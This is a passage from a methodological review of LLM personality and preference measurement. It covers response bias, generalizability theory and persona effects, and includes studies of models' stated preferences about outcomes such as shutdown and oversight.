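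Restricting the prompts did not help the other traits in the same way. For responsiveness, the correlation fell from 0.18 to −0.42, so models that called themselves more responsive tended to receive lower ratings on the prompts written to test it. The human ratings behind the −0.42 had a reliability of about zero, so the reversal can't be interpreted. Even across all the prompts, two people who rated the same response often disagreed, most of all about responsiveness and deference. The judges also disagreed about deference, with their ratings correlating at only 0.32, compared with 0.83 for guardedness. Guardedness is therefore the best candidate for a larger study, with many more prompts on which cautious and bold models would respond differently.

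## Response bias in 56 models

A general tendency to agree could affect all five of Contreras's scales. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much response biases like this one contribute to the differences between models. They gave 56 default models a Big Five questionnaire and a set of risk-taking tests that many people had already taken. Response bias accounted for most of the differences, in behavioral tasks as well as in questionnaires.

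### Separating trait from bias

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", raises a neuroticism score. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", should lower it, so researchers flip those answers before adding them up, turning a 5 into a 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. An anxious respondent will agree with the first item and disagree with the second, while a respondent that agrees with everything will agree with both.

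Meyer and colleagues write each answer, before any flipping, as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and b is its response bias. The keying, k, is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Over many items the errors mostly cancel, which leaves two averages:

- forward-keyed items: F = θ + b
- reverse-keyed items: R = 2m − θ + b

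The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. Half their difference therefore gives the trait, θ = m + (F − R)/2, and half their sum gives the bias, b = (F + R)/2 − m. The table applies these formulas to three invented respondents.

| Respondent (invented) | F | R | Trait | Bias | Neuroticism from forward items only | Neuroticism from reverse items only |
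|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Model B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Person C | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 | +0.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Model A appears much more neurotic than model B on forward-keyed items but less neurotic on reverse-keyed items. Person C gets nearly the same score on both sets of items.

The same logic works for a whole group. Suppose that trait levels vary across respondents with variance σθ², that bias varies with variance σb², and that the two are unrelated. The covariance of F and R is then σb² − σθ², and each average has variance σθ² + σb², so their correlation is

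ρ = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together, and ρ is positive. Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σb² / (σθ² + σb²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 across the models, so bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, of the differences between them. Across people, ρ was −0.82, so bias accounts for 9%.

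### Differences between the models

The 46 open models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and included nearly every suitable instruction-tuned model in that size range on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The ten proprietary models were three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. Every item appeared in a new conversation, and the models answered at temperature zero, so they always gave their most probable answer.

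The Big Five questionnaire was the 300-item IPIP-NEO that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, with answers from 20,993 people for comparison. The risk-taking tests included questionnaires on topics such as impulsiveness and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. 1,507 people had taken them. Together the two sets contained 29 instruments, counting each separately scored scale or task as one.

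The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse averages for each Big Five trait.

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

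These correlations imply a bias share of 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Five models, including Llama 3.2 1B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the share is still about 78–87%. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so a shared habit of agreeing with the user can't explain the result.

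The 84% for neuroticism is easy to misread, because it describes the raw answers. Flipping the reverse-keyed answers removes much of the bias from the final score. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the final score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

On a scale with no reverse-keyed items, all of the bias remains. The neuroticism scale has 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60, so p is 0.45 and only a tenth of each model's bias remains. By this formula, bias would account for only about 5% of the differences between the models' final neuroticism scores, ignoring random error. The title's claim about "apparent psychological profiles" is therefore much stronger for unbalanced questionnaires than for balanced ones like this. But on this balanced questionnaire, the models all scored close to the midpoint on each trait, so there was little left to measure once the bias had canceled.

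### Why lopsided scales look reliable

Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, but response bias can raise this too. Let t be the trait's share of the variance in each answer and s the bias's share. After flipping, two items with the same keying correlate at t + s. Two items with opposite keying correlate at t − s, because flipping one of them also flips its bias. In a long scale, the average correlation between items is

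t + (1 − 2p)²s

The next table applies this to the two invented cases from the start of the report. In the method-heavy case, t is 0.10 and s is 0.60; in the trait-heavy case, t is 0.45 and s is 0.25.

| Reverse-keyed items | Method-heavy case | Trait-heavy case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The models' answers resemble the method-heavy case. The average correlation between items was about zero on balanced instruments, but 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On the latter, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96. Most researchers would take values this high as proof of a good scale. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people.

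The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when Meyer and colleagues showed models their earlier answers, reversed the order of the options, or read answers from the models' probabilities instead of having them write a reply. It differed little between smaller and larger models. Trouble with the word "not" doesn't explain the result, because leaving out the personality items that contain a negation changed the forward-reverse correlations by at most 0.08.

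However, a long scale can still be useful when the average correlation between its items is near zero. If 60 items had an average correlation of 0.05, alpha would be 0.76, because adding up many answers reduces the influence of what is specific to each item. The steep decline shows that bias inflates consistency on lopsided scales, but not that a long, balanced scale measures nothing.

A model's profile also depends on which items a researcher uses, so someone could choose items that make a model look anxious or reckless. For 14 instruments with both kinds of item, Meyer and colleagues scored each model once from each kind and found large gaps between the two profiles. Their index of bias, averaged over these instruments, was 0.09 for the average person and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for the models.

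### Behavioral tasks have the same problem

A choice between two lotteries can also be forward-keyed or reverse-keyed. If the riskier lottery is option B in one problem and option A in the next, a model that likes risk will switch letters, while one that prefers the letter B or the last option will choose B both times. When a task balanced the two arrangements, the models' choices were hardly consistent, and in one task alpha was −0.52. The tasks seemed to do slightly worse than the questionnaires.

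The "decisions from description" task is harder to interpret because the position of the risky option changed with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that was cautious about gains and bold about losses would look inconsistent even if it had no preference for a particular letter.

The result still matters for any comparison between a questionnaire and a task. When the two don't correlate, the self-report may still be accurate, because an unreliable task can't correlate with it. A task can also be repeatable and still measure mostly bias. In the card game from *The Personality Illusion*, turning over more cards always counts as more risk, so a model that tends to give high numbers would look reckless every time.

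The models' biases were most stable within one questionnaire or one type of instrument, and less stable between self-reports and tasks. This method variance can hide any agreement between a questionnaire and a task.

This defense of self-reports applies only to tasks with numbered or lettered answers. Jung and colleagues scored reference letters, which a model writes without choosing a number or an option letter, so a preference for certain numbers or options can't have distorted them. Response bias in the questionnaire could still have weakened the match between the self-reports and the reference letters.

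### The ten proprietary models

The proprietary models were less biased, with an average index of 0.23 compared with 0.48 for the open models. On the Big Five, the typical size of their bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double that for openness and extraversion, with neuroticism in between. Even so, their forward and reverse averages correlated positively, but more weakly than the open models' did. Meyer and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive because ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

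Bias can be small even when the correlation is positive, because ρ depends on the ratio of bias to trait differences. If the proprietary models are about as biased as people on agreeableness but their averages are still positively correlated, they probably differ very little in agreeableness. Fifty assistants with similar traits could have a high bias share for the same reason, even if none of them had much bias.

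Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, and by this standard even the proprietary models are clearly more biased. They argue that averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. But it also cancels out opposite tendencies to agree and disagree, so the average person will look less biased than almost any individual. Comparing the models with the median person's bias is fairer, and the best models do reasonably well on that comparison.

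Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. Correlations between size and the amount of bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none was significant.

### How far the result extends

Half of the models have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and each counts as much as Claude or GPT-5.4. Variance is sensitive to extreme cases, so a group of small models that mostly repeat one answer can raise the bias share for the whole sample. The 81–90% bias share describes the models on Hugging Face in early 2026 well, but it probably overstates response bias in the few large models that most people use.

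Temperature zero could also exaggerate the bias. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 30% and each of the other four answers 17.5%, it will answer "agree" every time at temperature zero. But response bias also appears at temperature 1, where models sample answers according to their probabilities. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), 206 open models answered a questionnaire at that temperature, and their raw scores correlated at about 0.6 with a short measure of the tendency to agree.

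Some of the bias may come from the instruments, since all 29 were written for people. A model has no true answer to "I like to go to parties", and may default to a number it often picks. If so, questions that apply to models should produce less bias, and Contreras's imperfect check suggested that they do.

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Reverse-keyed items alone can't correct for it, because a model with this tendency will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", exactly as a calm respondent would. The formula counts this as trait, so the remaining 10–19% of the differences may not all be trait either. One remedy is to make the respondent choose between equally flattering statements about different traits, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does with a Big Five questionnaire.

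### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

If a general habit shapes answers to many questionnaires, scores for unrelated traits should rise and fall together. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, empathy, anxiety, religion and politics. They reduced each questionnaire to the main dimension on which the models' answers differed, then looked for patterns across all 45.

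A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the next largest explained 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the main dimension above 0.50 in absolute value. The correlations were 0.95 for a questionnaire on empathy, 0.94 for one on mindfulness and 0.91 for one on the need for definite answers. Discriminant validity is poor because instruments for very different traits largely rank the models along the same dimension.

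The method makes the overlap look somewhat larger than it would with ordinary trait scores. It reduced a six-trait personality questionnaire to one number, which captured whatever separated the models most. Two questionnaires could share this main dimension and still measure different narrower traits.

Plisiecki and colleagues think the dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To test this, three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and each effect remained after adjusting for the other. But the six properties together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

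A tendency to agree with statements may explain some of the rest. Items that correlated positively with the dimension include "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", but also "I consider the people I work with to be my friends". Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a low number indicates agreement. If the models used that scoring, those high on the dimension also tended to agree with "How I dress is important to me" and "I often act on the spur of the moment".

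But response bias can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked the models to answer the same items on the same scales as a typical human would, the variance between models fell by about 61%. A fixed preference for high or low numbers should have persisted. Some of the bias may appear only when a model has to answer as itself and the question doesn't fit a language model.

In the study of 206 models, Plisiecki and colleagues split the dimension into two scales, one for distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and the other for warmth, absorption and meaning. The scales correlated at 0.36, but only at 0.03 after a statistical correction for the tendency to agree, so nearly all of their overlap seems to have been response bias. An earlier test on 41 models used three versions of the questionnaire with no sentences in common. Across versions, scores correlated at 0.84 for the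 same scale and 0.27 for different scales. This is much better discriminant validity, but every version used rating scales, so the test didn't measure agreement with behavior.

The Big Five did worse in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 244 models from 49 families. The study first checked five Big Five questionnaires and found that their original items did not suitably describe a language model, but that items adapted for models could. It then used the questionnaire that did best in this check, but differences between models still made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one trait.

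With correlations that high, a second method could hardly pass Campbell and Fiske's stricter requirement. Users' ratings or a behavioral task would have to correlate with the questionnaire at more than 0.92 for the same trait, which is higher than the 0.90 between GPT-4o's two questionnaires. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning had shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. If tuning shifts some models further than others, several desirable traits will rise together, and reverse-keyed items won't separate them.

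Some differences between models are stable and not a matter of response bias, though. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, pleasant or moral they are. They then removed both the judgments the models shared and each model's general lean toward high or low ratings. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from a model's distinctive ratings of particular words, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the others than from other models' ratings. However, nobody has yet shown that these word judgments predict how a model behaves.

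## How much of a score comes from the instrument

An instrument can affect a model's answers through more than the model's tendency to agree. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) put the same nine scenarios to models in two formats. In one, the model voted for or against paying a stated yearly tax. In the other, an open question, it named the highest tax it would accept. A Claude Haiku model's median answers to the open question ranged from $575 to $1,650 across the scenarios, yet it voted yes to $3,000 every time, even though the vote assumed a lower income. Its open answers also became 2.8 times as large when it reasoned before giving a figure. A habit of saying yes could explain the votes, but not this increase.

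Generalizability theory can estimate how much of the difference between models comes from the format, which we can't learn just from seeing that two formats disagree. This statistical framework, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variance in a set of scores among the things a researcher varied, such as the model, the trait, the instrument and the repetition.

### Trait and method variance in a crossed design

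Suppose a researcher measures every trait in every model several times with each instrument. The differences between models then have five possible sources. The last column of the table expresses each source in terms of the basic trait-method model, where ρ is the correlation between traits and μ is the correlation between methods.

| Source | What it means for a model | In the basic model |
|---|---|---|
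| Model | Scores high on every trait with every instrument | a²ρ + b²μ |
| Model × trait | Scores high on one trait with every instrument | a²(1 − ρ) |
| Model × instrument | Scores high on every trait with one instrument | b²(1 − μ) |
| Model × trait × instrument | Scores high on one trait with one instrument | 0 |
| Residual | Gives different answers when asked again | error |

The model × trait component is the gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations across methods, which is the comparison Campbell and Fiske trusted most. The model × instrument component is ordinary method variance, such as a general tendency to give high ratings on one questionnaire. The basic statistical model has no term for the three-way component, model × trait × instrument. A language model would add to this component if it called itself cautious but gambled freely in a card game, while its other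 traits looked the same in the self-report and the game. *An examination of G-theory methods for modeling multitrait-multimethod data* (Woehr, Putka and Bowler, 2012) explored this connection between the two approaches.

Researchers use the components to calculate a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in a score that would remain if the instruments and repetitions were chosen again. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show how far this coefficient can fall below ordinary reliability. In the example, language models rate how appropriate 120 written requests are. Repeated ratings from one model with one prompt agree at about 0.93, but the coefficient is only 0.74 when it accounts for the choice of prompt and model. Running the same prompt five times raises it to 0.78. Giving two prompts once to each of two models raises it to 0.88,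 with one fewer call.

### Five ways to ask about a preference

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the theory to stated preferences, so a "trait" here is a model's stated willingness to accept a certain outcome. The study is part of research on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they also used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which of these caused the disagreement.

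Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The study tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. It presented each outcome to each model five times with each of five instruments.

In one instrument, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted which it would choose. Two were "ramps", in which the model collected points but one option also had a downside that grew in steps. The score was the step at which the model stopped taking the points. One ramp described the steps in numbers and the other in words. In the last instrument, the model was asked how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

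These scores have different units, so Hung gave each model's scores on each instrument the same average and spread. This removes a model's general lean toward high or low scores. It also sets the model and model × instrument components to zero, so the study can't measure ordinary method variance. It can still measure whether a model ranks the outcomes the same way on every instrument.

The analysis needed a score in every cell, which only five of the models had. Here are the components for those five.

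| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the ordering that all models and instruments share | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Outcome × instrument: changes in that ordering from one instrument to another | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome: a model's own ordering, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × outcome × instrument: a model's own ordering on one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
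| Residual: changes between repetitions | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Two of these components are specific to a model and reproducible when Hung repeats the same question. The instrument's share of their sum is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

Sampling error would make this share larger than zero even if the instruments all measured the same thing. To find out how much larger, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences and the instruments had no effect on them. The share averaged 27.8%, exceeded 36.5% in 5% of the simulations, and never passed 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one model or instrument.

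The 87.6% leaves out everything the models have in common, so it is not the share of a model's answer that the instrument determines. The five models' orderings, averaged over the instruments, correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95. Because the models were this similar, they had few stable differences, and even a modest instrument effect would be large by comparison.

The instruments also gave different rankings of the 15 outcomes when results were averaged over all eight models. Forced choice and predicting that choice correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86, but forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Correlations over 15 outcomes have a margin of error of about 0.5, so some agreement between the two types of instrument is still possible. The negative correlation may also come from a mistake in the verbal ramp's direction,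 because Hung had to write the wording for its favorable end. Forced choice and predicting that choice use nearly the same question, much like the two Big Five questionnaires that Serapio-García and colleagues gave GPT-4o.

### How many instruments a dependable score needs

With five instruments and five repetitions of each, every outcome has 25 scores per model. Averaging divides the instrument-specific variance by 5 and the residual by 25, so the generalizability coefficient is

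0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

The coefficient is 0.051 with one instrument and one repetition, and 0.348 with five of each. Doubling the repetitions to ten raises it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. With five instruments, it could not exceed 0.42 even with unlimited repetitions. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 instruments to reach 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases.

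The number of instruments needed is very uncertain because the stable component, 0.0279, was estimated from only five models and has a rough 95% range from almost zero to 0.07. About 15 instruments would be enough if the component were 0.07, but no realistic number would be enough if it were near zero. The instrument's share is more certain, because it would still be 74% with a stable component of 0.07.

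The 38 also answers a narrower question than Hung suggests. Hung applies the coefficient to the ranking a model gives the 15 outcomes, but the formula counts only what distinguishes that ranking from other models' rankings. Someone who wants to know whether a model would rather face criticism or shutdown doesn't care whether other models agree. For that purpose, the shared ordering belongs with the signal, and the shared changes between instruments belong with the error:

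(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

By this formula, about 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80. No study in this field has used that many, but 11 is a more practical target than 38.

Both estimates treat the instruments as interchangeable measures of the same thing. Kishore warns that rewording a prompt creates a different instrument if it changes what the prompt measures. If a trade-off question and a forced choice measure different things, an average over many such instruments could be very stable and still hard to interpret. A shared error can also raise the coefficient. In Kishore's simulation, every model and prompt favored longer texts, and this bias counted as signal.

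### Preferences that carried over, and missing answers

Hung also analyzed each outcome separately. We can use the components from those analyses to calculate the expected correlation across models between two instruments' scores, if each score averages five repetitions. This is the same-trait, cross-method correlation from the earlier sections.

| Outcome | Generalizability coefficient, five instruments | Implied correlation between two instruments |
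|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Criticism | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Engaging work | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Shutdown | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Weight deletion | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruments agree about as well on human oversight as Zou and colleagues' chatbots and their users did on agreeableness. But this is the highest of 15 estimates from five models, so it is probably partly due to luck. Weight deletion, the permanent erasure of a model, had the largest instrument-specific component of the 15 outcomes. The models therefore differed on it, but in a different order on each instrument, so its estimate of zero doesn't mean that they were indifferent.

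Including the three models that Hung excluded could have changed these results. Claude gave usable answers to only 63.3% of the scored questions and refused 18.4%. Hermes, a variant of Llama 3.1 70B, gave malformed answers to 54.3%, often because it reached the length limit. Llama 3.1 70B itself had fewer unusable answers, but enough to leave gaps. The instrument also affected how often answers were usable, with 71.9% for the trade-off question and 92.3% for the verbal ramp. The instrument can therefore determine whether a model gets a score at all, and the 87.6% doesn't include this effect.

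Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its answers to the trade-off question were exactly zero. Rescaling such scores to the same spread as the other models' scores makes a few stray answers look like a full set of preferences. This can't explain the main result, which held without Gemini and without the trade-off question.

Hung carried out the study in a short research sprint and collected the main data in 102 minutes. Hung planned a behavioral task in which the model's choices would have led to rewards or penalties, but never built it. All the calls went through one service and used one language. The study is good evidence that different questions about preferences get different answers, but it didn't test whether any of those answers match behavior.

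### Differences in how models judge words

Few stable differences between models remained in Hung's data, but the study had only 15 outcomes to find them in. Kriegmair and Wulff used a much larger set of stimuli, the more than 100,000 words that ten open models rated on qualities such as excitement and morality. Their method separates a model's distinctive judgments from its response bias without the reverse-keyed items that Meyer and colleagues relied on. It splits each rating into

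rating = overall average + word + model + model × word + noise

The word term is the judgment that models share. The model term is each model's general tendency across words, which Kriegmair and Wulff call bias, and the model × word term is the judgment distinctive to each model. Each model rated every word five times with some randomness in its output, so the analysis can separate distinctive judgments from noise.

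Across 14 qualities and 74.9 million ratings, the shared judgments accounted for an average of 32.1% of the variance and the distinctive ones for 16.9%. Bias and noise made up the other 51.0%. Chance can't explain the distinctive share, because that share was below 0.033% when the same analysis was run on simulated data without any distinctive judgments.

The distinctive judgments are also fairly repeatable. Even if all of the 51.0% were noise, averaging five ratings would give them a reliability of about 16.9 / (16.9 + 51.0/5), or 0.62. A model's distinctive judgments on different qualities are also related. When Kriegmair and Wulff predicted them for one quality from the other 13, the model's own distinctive judgments explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' did. With the raw ratings, which still contain the shared judgments and the bias, the ratio was only 1.16 to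 1.49. These ratios don't show how accurate the predictions were, since a ratio of 3 could mean explaining 60% of the variance against 20%, or 3% against 1%.

This is better evidence of real differences between models than most questionnaires have provided, because neither a fixed lean nor random noise can produce it. But each quality had only one prompt, so the 16.9% may include judgments that would change if the question were asked differently. In Hung's data, the two model-specific components together make up 21% of the variance, which is close to the share in the word ratings, but only an eighth of that 21% was stable across instruments. With a single instrument, Hung could not have separated the two components, and the whole 21% would have looked like individuality. The pattern across qualities makes a similar drop in the stable share less likely for the word ratings, but all 14 prompts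 asked for a single number, so they hardly differ as methods.

The method may remove broad traits along with bias. A model that treated everything as morally significant would rate most words high on morality, and the analysis would count this as bias. Such bias stood out most in the morality ratings. Without reverse-keyed items, we can't tell from these ratings whether the cause is a moral outlook or a tendency to choose high numbers.

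A narrower trait could still appear as a pattern among the distinctive judgments, as it does in people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzed a survey that people had taken more than once. With each question's average removed, 54.8% of the variance came from a person's stable answers to particular questions, and only 6.4% from a general tendency to answer high or low. Human traits are patterns within that 54.8%. For example, someone who enjoys parties usually enjoys meeting strangers too.

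Kriegmair and Wulff looked for patterns across ratings of different qualities of the same word, which can arise without any trait. If a model interprets "bass" as a fish and not a guitar, its ratings of the word's sound, taste and smell will all be unusual, and each will help predict the others. To find something like a trait, researchers would need to show that a model's unusual ratings of some words predict its ratings of different but related words. If a model rated "skydiving" as unusually exciting, it should also rate "gambling" and "racing" as unusually exciting, even when the question is asked in another form.

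## Why some studies find agreement and others do not

Correlations between two measures of the same trait range from below zero to 0.90 in these studies. Much of this spread arises because the studies compared different things. Some compared many personas given to one model, some compared one model under different settings, and some compared different models without personas.

| Study | What it compares | Cases | Methods | Typical same-trait, cross-method correlation | Published figures on different traits |
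|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Short biographies given to one model | 1,250 prompts per model | Two questionnaires | 0.80–0.90 in the models that passed | Averages for each model |
| Zou and colleagues | Assigned personas | 500 chatbots | Questionnaires, users' ratings | 0.32 | Within each method |
| Huang and Hadfi | Assigned personas | 100 | Questionnaire, ratings by copies of the model | About 0.90 for conscientiousness | None |
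| Zhang and colleagues | Assigned personas | 75 or 100 | Questionnaire, scenario choices, open-ended answers | 0.61–0.73 | Pass rates |
| *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* | Settings of one model | 54 per model | Questions about a behavior, task in a separate conversation | −0.66 to 0.53, depending on the task | Each task analyzed separately |
| Contreras | Default models | 25 | Questionnaire, people's ratings | 0.09 | Can be calculated from the published scores |
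| Jung and colleagues | Default models | 16 | Questionnaires, everyday tasks | Weakly positive at best, negative for sexism and racism | Between questionnaires |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Default models | 25 | Questionnaire, advice | No clear relationship in scatterplots | None |
| Hung | Default models | 5 | Five ways of asking about preferences | 0.00–0.63, depending on the outcome | Variance components |

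The highest correlations come from studies in which a prompt described a character and the same model produced both scores. A persona doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since the correlation with users' ratings in Zou and colleagues' study was only 0.32. The last column has little in it because a complete matrix also needs the correlations between one trait's self-report and another trait's rating or behavior, and most papers don't report these.

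### One prompt behind two scores

A persona prompt can change both what a model says about itself and what it does. If the prompt is the only link between the self-report and behavior scores, they will correlate across personas at p × q, where p is the correlation between the assigned trait level and the self-report score, and q is the correlation between the assigned trait level and the behavior score.

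When researchers set trait levels by prompt, self-reports usually follow the prompt closely, so p is near 1 and the correlation is close to q. Persona studies therefore mostly measure how much the prompt changes behavior, a form of instruction-following. They find little agreement when the prompt barely affects behavior, as with Zou and colleagues' introverted chatbots.

Default models have no such prompt, so p × q drops out. Their self-reports and behavior can agree only if training has affected both in the same way. The next table shows three invented models, each tested without a persona and with two personas. Each persona shifts every model's self-rating by 1.5 points and its observed caution by 0.8.

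| Model (invented) | Self-rated: reckless persona | Self-rated: no persona | Self-rated: cautious persona | Observed: reckless persona | Observed: no persona | Observed: cautious persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Y | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Z | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Within each model, self-rated and observed caution correlate at 1.00 across the personas. Across the three models without personas, the correlation is 0. Pooling all nine cases would give a correlation of 0.90 and hide the lack of agreement between models. A developer checking whether a persona prompt works needs the within-model correlation, while someone choosing between X, Y and Z needs the between-model one.

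Within Zhang and colleagues' study, the prompt affected how closely self-reports matched other measures. Self-reported creative imagination correlated with the persona's scenario choices at 0.91 when the description listed the persona's traits, but at 0.48 to 0.59 with the four descriptions that didn't, although the models and questions were the same. The self-reports' match with the website's votes also fell, from 0.95 with listed traits to about 0.30 when the description came from quotations. Listing the traits may also have spread the personas further apart, which would raise the correlations.

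The persona effect explains the high correlations, but not why default models' self-reports match their behavior so poorly. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

### Perhaps models have no broad traits

A model's training doesn't require it to be equally cautious about medicine, money and code. If its caution depends entirely on the situation, the question of how cautious it is in general has no correct answer, and a good study should find a correlation near zero between self-reported and observed caution. Meyer and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since models are designed to respond to context. They suggest that the only stable tendencies may be those that developers trained in, deliberately or by accident, but they warn against concluding too soon that models have no dispositions.

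The best evidence for this explanation is the openness result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Personas made the openness scores fairly repeatable, but they still hardly predicted behavior in the tasks. Song and colleagues also found that a model favoring one agreeable reply was no more likely to favor another, which supports this explanation too.

On the other hand, observers can see differences between models. When people and LLM judges rated the same 300 responses in Contreras's study, their average ratings of each model's guardedness correlated at 0.78. That would be very unlikely if the models all behaved alike. But the responses came from only 20 prompts, so the agreement doesn't show that a model guarded about fake driver's licenses is also guarded about medication. The reliability of people's ratings doesn't show this either, because Contreras split each model's ratings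 into random halves, which could both include ratings of the same response.

A lack of broad traits also can't be the whole explanation. If models had only narrow habits, their answers to narrow questions should match their behavior well, but answers to Blandfort and Pawar's questions about particular situations correlated with behavior at only 0.04.

### Perhaps human questionnaires don't fit

If questions written for people don't apply to a model, its answers may contain little besides response bias. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, which strongly supports this.

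Contreras's results seem to conflict with that finding. On the new questionnaire, average scores from ordinarily worded and reverse-worded statements differed by at most 0.22 points within each trait, which Contreras reports as a check on the tendency to agree. But this gap and Meyer and colleagues' percentage measure different things. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, the gap is

F − (2m − R) = F + R − 2m = 2b

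or twice the average bias. Suppose that one model's bias is +0.5, another's is −0.5, and their trait levels are identical. The average gap is zero, yet bias accounts for all of the difference between the two models. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, so a small average gap is compatible with their result.

The samples also differ. Many of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models are small, while Contreras's 25 include far more of the leading ones, which are less biased. A more direct comparison would correlate the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages across Contreras's 25 models. This is possible with the Big Five Inventory, because 16 of its 44 items are reverse-keyed and Contreras has published the models' answers.

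Contreras's data suggest that wording matters. On the inventory's extraversion scale, the same models had a gap of 0.635 points, nearly three times the largest gap on the new questionnaire. Yet the new questionnaire predicted people's ratings at only 0.09 on average, so better-fitting questions may reduce bias without making self-reports accurate. Huang and Hadfi's personas reproduced the trait levels assigned in their prompts almost perfectly on a questionnaire designed for humans, so its items can convey information about a trait when the model has that information.

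### Perhaps training shapes self-description separately

Developers train models both to talk about themselves and to do tasks, often with different examples and different rewards. A model could learn to call itself open-minded from one set of examples and learn to write reference letters from another. Its self-description would then be stable, and might be detailed, without accurately describing its behavior.

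This would explain some of the largest mismatches. Claude Opus 4.6 rated its guardedness about two standard deviations below the average of Contreras's 25 models, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Separate training could also produce the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found, if the developers who worked hardest on offensive statements did not address subtler biases.

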